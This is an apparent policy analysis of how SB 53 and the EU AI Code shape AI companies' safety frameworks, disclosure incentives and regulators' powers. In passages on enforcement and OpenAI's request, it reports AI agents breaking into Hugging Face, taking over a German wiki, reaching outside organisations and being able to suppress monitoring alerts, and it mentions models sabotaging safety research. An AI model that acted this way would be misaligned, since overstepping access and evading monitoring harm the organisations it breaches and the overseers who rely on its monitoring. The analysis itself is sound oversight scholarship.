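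The grades are weaker evidence than the page counts. Seven outside experts graded the companies on 37 indicators in six areas, choosing their own weights, and the institute averaged the results. The overall grade also covers matters such as military contracts and the treatment of whistleblowers. OpenAI's grade appears to have fallen, but it scored 2.28 and a C+ starts at 2.3. The grades also reflect the institute's own views, since one indicator is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is scientific consensus that it is safe.

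The grades for safety frameworks are more relevant. Anthropic received a B-, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C- and xAI a D. The Future of Life Institute credits these five with publishing fuller frameworks "as US/EU compliance deadlines near", but offers no evidence that the deadlines caused the changes. It also says the frameworks sometimes lack quantitative thresholds, independent audits and clear decision authority. At OpenAI, for example, leaders can override the Safety Advisory Group, and it is unclear who at Google DeepMind could stop a release against the executives' wishes.

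### What companies already did voluntarily

In December 2025, Anthropic described SB 53 as making existing practices mandatory. It cited its system cards and its Responsible Scaling Policy, which dates from 2023, and wrote that other labs had voluntarily adopted similar approaches. The page counts support this for the three leading companies, whose documents had reached roughly their present length before either law applied.

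A law can have an effect by preventing changes. If Anthropic would otherwise have cut its framework from 33 pages to 10, a law that kept it at 34 would have had a large effect. Anthropic made a version of this argument, writing that the law ensures companies can't quietly abandon their commitments later. Nobody can observe what companies would have written without the law, but researchers can check whether they stopped loosening their frameworks.

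Companies don't seem to have stopped weakening their written commitments. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) traced 710 commitments through twelve framework revisions at seven companies. Before 2026, 78% of the material changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document. From 2026, the figure was 72%. The six-point difference is too small to mean much across twelve revisions, and Zhu makes no causal claim. Language models did much of the classification, and no second person checked it independently.

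Meta's 2026 revision added 57 commitments to its framework, but it also loosened the response to a high risk from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". Without safeguards, Muse Spark met Meta's high-risk threshold for chemical and biological weapons. Under the new wording, Meta judged that it could release the model because safeguards reduced the risk to "moderate or lower". The old wording also called for reducing the risk to moderate, so the practical difference may be smaller than the two phrases suggest.

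Companies' safety frameworks had room to improve when SB 53 took effect. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest was Anthropic's 34%. A company that adopted all the best practices found across the twelve would have scored 54%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate.

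Half a year later, the Future of Life Institute's reviewers still criticized vague thresholds. The two assessments aren't fully independent, because the institute used indicators and evidence from SaferAI, where Stelling and colleagues did their study. The institute's panel also graded differently, so the difference between the two results doesn't measure progress.

### Whether the changes match the wording of the laws

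Some of Meta's additions match what SB 53 requires. The law requires companies to publish the results of their risk assessments, which Meta now does, and to state how far third parties were involved. The 2025 table lists no outside evaluators for Llama 4, while the 2026 index lists eight organisations for Muse Spark, including Apollo Research and SecureBio. Some of that detail may come from Meta's answers to the institute's survey rather than its published report.

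But companies also became more open about things that neither law requires them to publish. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* reviewed 13 organisations and found that the leading ones had made "significant" progress in sharing information about how people use their models, and moderate progress in sharing user feedback and supporting research on the models' effects on society. A general move towards openness could therefore explain part of what looks like compliance with the laws.

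Borrowed wording is more direct evidence of legal influence, although it doesn't always make a framework better. Microsoft used to promise a discussion of possible improvements to its framework every six months. It now promises one at least every twelve months, which is the minimum frequency for reviews under both the Code and SB 53. In its changelog, Microsoft justified the less frequent schedule by saying it adjusted the timing "to align with regulatory obligations".

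xAI also made its framework less specific. Until June 2026, its conditions for release included the numerical limit on dishonesty in the MASK benchmark. As Zhu records, xAI replaced this with a statement that it applies acceptance criteria to each systemic risk, "incorporating a margin of security". This is close to the language of the Code.

The old threshold was poor, but an outsider could check whether a model met it. The new sentence would be true of a model with any score, so it is formulaic if xAI offers it as a reason for release. xAI published no explanation of the change, so the resemblance is the only evidence that the Code prompted it. The company may have given the AI Office a version with numbers.

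Both laws require companies to explain changes to their frameworks. Zhu checked whether a reader would learn from a company's own account of a revision that a particular commitment had changed, and in which direction. Readers would have missed 60% of material changes before 2026 and 67% from 2026 on. These figures come from only eight revisions, so they don't establish that explanations got worse, but they show no sign of improvement. Zhu argues that companies should have to list each change, because a company can justify a revision in general terms without identifying every commitment it altered.

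### Comparing companies

Public reporting grew the most at Meta, which didn't sign the Code. For Mistral, a signatory, the institute found no published safety framework and no dangerous-capability tests for its flagship model. Mistral may have filed good documents that outsiders can't read, so the Code could have had an effect that public reporting doesn't show.

Harmful manipulation offers better evidence of whether the laws changed what companies wrote, because the Code names it as a risk and SB 53 doesn't. Anthropic tested whether Opus 4.7 could run campaigns to suppress votes or polarise a country. Google measured how far Gemini changed people's beliefs in a study with human participants. The institute found no manipulation tests in the documents for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 or Meta's Muse Spark, and xAI tested only the related problems of dishonesty and sycophancy.

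Both companies with clear tests for manipulation had signed the Code, but of the six American and European companies in the index, only Meta hadn't. If two of the six had run these tests for reasons unrelated to the Code, there would still be a two-in-three chance that both were signatories.

Meta and xAI, which published little in 2025, added an average of 28.5 pages, while Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which already published a lot, added an average of one. Nearly all of the difference comes from Meta. xAI's card for Grok 4.1 dates from November 2025, before SB 53 took effect, so it can't be a response to a duty already in force. Companies that had published almost nothing also had the most room to add pages.

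Meta had reasons besides SB 53 to write more. The institute's reviewers noticed that Meta's attitude to the risks of advanced AI had shifted after a change of leadership. Muse Spark also reached the high-risk level for chemical and biological weapons, and a company releasing such a model has more to explain, whatever the law requires. SB 53 probably contributed to Meta's fuller report, but Meta's case alone isn't enough to separate the law's effect from these other causes.

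DeepSeek and Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI, published no details of tests for these dangers in either year. This is some evidence against a worldwide trend that would have changed what Meta published anyway. But Chinese companies are a poor control group, because voluntary safety commitments are less common in China and companies there respond more to draft rules and government standards.

Models changed too quickly for a reliable before-and-after comparison, even within one company. OpenAI went from o3 to GPT-5.5 in about a year, and a more capable model needs different tests. Evidence collection for the index also ended two months before the Commission gained its enforcement powers, so the index can't show any effect of enforcement.

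### Anthropic's two frameworks

On 19 December 2025, Anthropic became the first major AI company to set out how it would comply with SB 53, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). It published the Frontier Compliance Framework and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. Anthropic wrote that the voluntary policy would reflect what the company thought best practice should be, even where this went beyond or differed from the law.

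Anthropic's separation of its compliance framework from its voluntary policy probably limits which of its commitments the law can enforce. SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its safety framework, and Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* puts the maximum penalty at $1 million per violation. If only the compliance framework counts as the safety framework, a promise to delay a release is enforceable under SB 53 only if it appears in that document.

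Until it revised its voluntary policy in 2026, Anthropic promised to pause training a model if the company's security wasn't good enough for the model's abilities. It now promises to delay development as needed if it has a significant lead over competitors. Anthropic explained this change publicly, but Zhu found that its account of the revision didn't mention 27 of the 86 material changes, even in general terms. One of the 27 was the removal of a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards.

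The split can also make a promise more binding but less precise. The old policy described plans for security audits, which Anthropic expected to include sampling its controls and hiring renowned outside experts to attack its systems. Anthropic removed these plans from the voluntary policy in 2026. The closest statement in the compliance framework is that Anthropic regularly tests its security controls and has them independently reviewed. California can enforce that statement more easily, but an auditor would have less to check.

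Anthropic isn't completely free to ignore its voluntary policy, because SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025). Anthropic might break this rule by claiming to follow a safeguard in the policy when it didn't. But the rule wouldn't stop the company from openly dropping the safeguard.

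A regulator could also argue that whatever document a company uses to decide on releases is its framework, even if the company calls it something else. Stelling and colleagues consider it legally unclear what counts as violating a framework, so this argument has some chance of succeeding. There is also a reasonable case for letting companies keep that document separate from the framework, since a company may promise more if it doesn't risk a penalty for every goal it writes down.

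Readers would then need to follow changes to the binding document at least as easily as changes to the voluntary one, but at Anthropic they can't. The company has published marked-up versions of most revisions to its voluntary policy. The changelog of its compliance framework describes four versions between December 2025 and July 2026, but Anthropic has removed the first three from its website, so readers can't check the changelog against them.

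## Incentives to write vaguely and powers to demand more

Keeping promises out of the binding framework is one way for a company to limit its legal risk. Writing vaguely may be another. The argument that these duties encourage vagueness has four steps:

1. The law punishes false or misleading statements.
2. A specific statement is easier to prove false than a vague one.
3. A company pays no penalty for being vague.
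4. So a company that wants to avoid penalties should write vaguely.

The developer in the earlier invented example wrote that it had added 3 points for elicitation because outside testers had beaten its scores by at most 2 points on its last three models. An email recording a 7-point gap on one of those models would disprove the 2-point claim. If the developer had written "we applied an appropriate safety margin", the same email would prove much less, because people can disagree about what is appropriate.

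### Honest mistakes and older laws

SB 53's ban on false or misleading statements exempts any statement that "was made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances", so a developer doesn't break the rule just by being wrong. Suppose a university team gets 55% out of the model in the example, showing that the 3-point allowance was too small. The developer's claim that 3 points were enough would probably still be lawful if its last three models really had shown gaps of 2 points or less. Publishing those gaps would help it prove that the allowance was reasonable.

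Vague statements still carry some legal risk, because the rule also covers misleading ones. "Below our threshold" can be true but misleading if the company's staff had concluded that adding a fair margin would put the total over the threshold. The state would have to prove what the staff believed and what a reader would have understood. "We are confident in our safeguards" carries even less risk, because American courts often dismiss general optimism as puffery, meaning talk that no reasonable person relies on.

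The good-faith exception applies only to SB 53's own rule. When California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face break-in, it relied on older laws. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* challenges OpenAI's assurances that its experimental tests ran under strict control and constant oversight. These assurances are specific enough to contradict with evidence. According to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Attorney General Rob Bonta also cited OpenAI's own October report that agents working inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts, and its research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise.

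Bonta also complained that the full extent of the violations was unknown because of OpenAI's "lack of transparency". Disclosing less would have strengthened that complaint, though a company's lawyers might conclude from his other accusation that OpenAI should have disclosed less.

SB 53's penalties are too small to give companies much reason to write vaguely. A large frontier developer has annual revenue above $500 million, so the maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is less than 0.2% of that. Companies probably worry more about the cost of a lawsuit, and about giving evidence to someone who could sue them for much more under another law.

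### The word "detailed" in the Code

The third step of the argument, that developers lose nothing by being vague, is mostly right about California, where a few uninformative sentences might satisfy the duty to publish summaries. It is less true of the EU Code, which requires a "detailed" justification. A signatory that files only "the risk is acceptable, with an appropriate margin" has broken its commitment, even if that statement is true.

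Breaking the Code isn't in itself a breach of the AI Act. But a vague Model Report makes the Commission more likely to ask formally for information, and under Article 101 it can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently gives "incorrect, incomplete or misleading" information in reply. A company that is vague again in its reply could therefore be fined. SB 53's rule on false statements doesn't include the word "incomplete".

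Confidentiality also makes it less risky to be specific. A developer that reports its 3-point allowance only to the AI Office doesn't disclose the figure to competitors or directly to people who might sue. Developers may therefore give more exact reasons under the Code than under SB 53.

### Whether a good reputation is worth the risk

The argument also leaves out what a company gains by being specific. That gain can start a chain of disclosures that economists call unravelling. Suppose four companies release models whose scores, after the safety margin, are 27, 10, 3 and 1 points below their limits. If none publishes its figure, customers assume the average, about 10 points. The company with 27 points gains by publishing. Customers then assume an average of about 5 for the other three, so the company with 10 points gains by publishing too. The remaining two average 2 points, so the company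 with 3 publishes, and customers can infer that the last company's score is the closest to its limit.

This only works if publishing is easy and customers can compare the figures. Frontier developers use different tests and set their own limits, so a gap of 10 points at one company might be less reassuring than a gap of 3 at another. Many customers care more about price and ability than about a biology threshold. Reputation seems to matter to some companies, since Anthropic published its Risk Report without a legal duty to do so. But a company can earn a reputation for openness by publishing a long document that omits the number its decision depended on.

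Evidence from securities law suggests that vague language can survive for a long time under a duty to disclose. Dyer, Lang and Stice-Lawrence (2017), in *The Evolution of 10-K Textual Disclosure*, used software to measure annual reports that US companies filed from 1996 to 2013 and sort their text into 150 topics. The median report roughly doubled in length, while boilerplate increased and specific detail became rarer. Three topics accounted for almost all the growth, one of which was risks to the business. Cazier, McMullin and Treu (2021) found that courts and the securities regulator were less likely to criticise these risk sections as inadequate when they were long and boilerplate. The comparison with AI is imperfect because warning investors about a risk can protect a listed company from lawsuits, which gives it a reason to list every risk it can think of. SB 53 offers no such protection,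 so a developer is more likely to write too little.

### What the Commission can demand

Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes three powers the Office has over providers of general-purpose models. The powers are designed to escalate in sequence and are backed by fines.

| Article | What the Commission can do | What it could find out or change in the invented example |
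|---|---|---|
| 91 | Demand documents and information | Why the developer chose 3 points instead of 8 |
| 92 | Evaluate the model, if necessary with independent experts | Whether anyone can get 54% out of it |
| 93 | Request safeguards, or that the provider restrict, withdraw or recall the model | Whether the model stays on sale |
| 101 | Fine the provider | Whether refusing to answer is worth it |

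The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The 3% limit applies to providers with turnover above €500 million. A provider with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, far more than SB 53's maximum for a single violation.

The European Commission says its "first tool of choice" is the technical compliance dialogue, in which the AI Office and a provider discuss the provider's practices. These dialogues may produce franker answers than formal demands, but they produce no public document.

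#### The requests of 24 August

Mätzler reports that the AI Office's first formal requests were titled "Simple request for information" and that providers of models with systemic risk got additional questions about Article 55. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, didn't name the recipients. She said some providers didn't get the request because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with them.

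Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports Virkkunen's account of the safety questions. The Commission wanted to know:

- how companies protect their models and physical infrastructure, so that neither people nor AI can steal a model;
- how much access they give external evaluators;
- what they do with safety recommendations from outside;
- how they monitor the use of a model after release.

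The Commission also sent requests about copyright to more than 30 companies, as Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) explains. Some accounts wrongly attach that figure to the safety questions.

None of the four subjects covers a company's reasons for finding a model's risks acceptable. The question about outside recommendations comes closest, because the answer could show who advised the company and whether it took the advice. The AI Office may have asked for more than Virkkunen described, and it should already have signatories' justifications in their Model Reports. But there is no public sign that it has used its formal powers to challenge any of those justifications.

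If a company doesn't answer, the Commission can send another request and may fine the company if it still doesn't reply. No fine or finding from the August requests has become public.

#### Further questions for OpenAI and Anthropic

The Commission has gone further over two of the summer's incidents, the Hugging Face break-in and one in which an Anthropic model gained access to three outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that the AI Office sent the requests after judging the documents both companies had volunteered insufficient. In November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarised the Commission's questions about how many incidents there had been, where they affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments and safety practices. The Commission also asked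 about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

These questions relate more directly to the reasons for a release. If OpenAI changed its risk assessment after the break-in, it should be able to explain whether its original justification for GPT-5.6 Sol still holds.

On 6 December the Commission was still assessing the replies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open in December or January. The companies might be able to use the AI Act's research exemption as a defence, since both incidents happened during testing. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment, but legal experts have questioned whether the Act applies that broadly. The first big case could therefore be decided on whether the Act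 applies, without settling what a good justification looks like.

The Commission's strongest power is to restrict, withdraw or recall models. Its spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, said on 11 September that it could do so "in extreme cases". The Commission had not publicly raised a recall in connection with specific incidents before (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

### What California can demand

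Only the Attorney General can sue for penalties under SB 53, and the amount depends on the violation's severity. A large developer risks a penalty if it fails to publish a required document, makes a prohibited false statement, doesn't report a serious incident or breaks its own framework. Publishing a vague summary isn't grounds for a penalty unless it has so little detail that it doesn't count as a summary. The Attorney General can use general state powers to subpoena documents, but SB 53 contains nothing like the Commission's power to evaluate a model.

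No public lawsuit appears to have sought penalties under SB 53. The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53, but a private group can't sue for those penalties. The caption of the state's November complaint cites the Unfair Competition Law and the public nuisance law, but not SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits "unlawful" business practices, so the state could use that law to argue that OpenAI broke SB 53.

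Using older laws makes sense for this incident because, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026), the break-in fell outside California's rules on disclosure and enforcement. The older laws also allow remedies beyond a penalty, and Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the ones he considers risky. OpenAI responded that the suit singled it out over a problem every major lab had identified, and that it had since published detailed technical and independent reports.

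Even if the state wins, the case may do little to clarify what SB 53 requires, because a nuisance ruling would not decide whether four uninformative sentences adequately summarize a risk assessment.

### Proposals for getting more of the reasoning

#### More detailed frameworks

On 10 November the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, published *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report on how California should implement SB 53, with Scott Singer as lead writer. Its title refers to the idea that companies should design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while government bodies verify their claims. The report counts the level of detail in safety frameworks among the early choices that will shape the law for years. It also concludes that California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models and make sure that companies report enough about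 serious incidents.

More detailed frameworks would help most with the first missing item, a criterion fixed before the results are known. If a framework had to name a score or a recognisable event for each threshold, readers could work out more of the decision themselves. But because SB 53 makes a framework binding, a company that had to be exact might choose limits it was sure to meet. California would need specialists to judge whether a limit was cautious or just convenient for the company. The state seems to be hiring some, since Michael Chen, who co-wrote the report, now works at the Office of Emergency Services.

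#### Verification and minimum standards

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, is more critical. It welcomes SB 53 as a first step but argues that the law would be "woefully inadequate" as a national standard, partly because it has no systematic way to check whether companies keep their commitments. Enforcement has to start from press reports, whistleblowers or the Attorney General's suspicions. This is a fair description of the law, which California Assembly committee staff called a "very light-touch approach".

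ARI also points out that SB 53 sets no minimum for the commitments. A company could write that it does almost nothing about catastrophic risks because it considers them unimportant. If a company found a serious risk in a model already on sale, the law wouldn't by itself require the company to reduce that risk. Even a company that had promised to reduce such risks could drop the promise by revising its framework.

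Independent verification would give readers a result they can trust and could reveal whether the company ran its tests as it described. Minimum standards would help in judging that result against a criterion, because a regulator could point to a limit the company hadn't chosen. Verification would require money, time before release and access to confidential material. Standards could also go out of date within a few months, which is why ARI wants a federal agency with the power to revise them.

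Uuk describes a similar demand in Europe. In an open letter, The Future Society, other groups and researchers including Stuart Russell urge the EU to build the capacity to verify providers' claims about computing power and test results. They also want the Commission to follow up its information requests with evaluations, fines and removal from the market where necessary. The AI Office would need more staff for this, and providers would have to give it deeper access to their models.

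#### OpenAI's request

On 21 August 2026 OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. According to Constantin, it was the first major AI lab to call for changes to the law, which it had once opposed. OpenAI wanted developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation, and to have stronger cybersecurity throughout development.

OpenAI proposed a narrow definition of such an incident, under which the model's conduct would have to be capable of bypassing another organisation's security controls and compromising its confidential information. That definition fits the Hugging Face break-in, but it might not cover the dormant German wiki that OpenAI's agents took over, which may have held nothing confidential. It would also exclude a model that sabotaged safety research inside its own company.

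The change would mainly help with the last item, what would reopen a decision, because an incident in testing can undermine the reasons for releasing a related model. Companies would have to pay for more monitoring, and the state would have to sort real warnings from harmless failures. But OpenAI didn't ask for a duty to publish the reasons for a release, so the biggest gap in SB 53 would remain. The legislative session ended ten days after the request, and no such amendment seems to have become law.

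#### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic and OpenAI have meanwhile agreed to let outsiders work inside their companies. Anthropic announced on 15 October that six METR employees would have access similar to its own staff's. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. In mid-November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

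These evaluators might be able to supply the information that is hardest to get from a system card, such as when a company fixed its threshold, whether scores were still rising when testing stopped, and which staff objected to the release. Reporting that "two of the eight people on the safety team wanted a larger margin" would tell readers a lot without revealing anything dangerous. A company would also find it harder to decide on a release first and write the justification later if an outsider had been present at both stages.

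The companies have to trust outsiders with some of their most valuable secrets, and staff may write less down if they know an evaluator could read it. Readers also have to trust the evaluators, as METR's heavily redacted assessment of Anthropic's research speed showed. METR works inside both companies, so anything it tends to overlook could go unnoticed at both.

Neither SB 53 nor the Code requires these arrangements, so a company could presumably end one that became uncomfortable. The European AI Office has set up a workshop on embedded evaluations of models with systemic risk, which suggests it is at least interested in them. If a later version of the Code made such access a commitment, a signatory that removed its evaluators before a difficult release would have to explain that to the Office.
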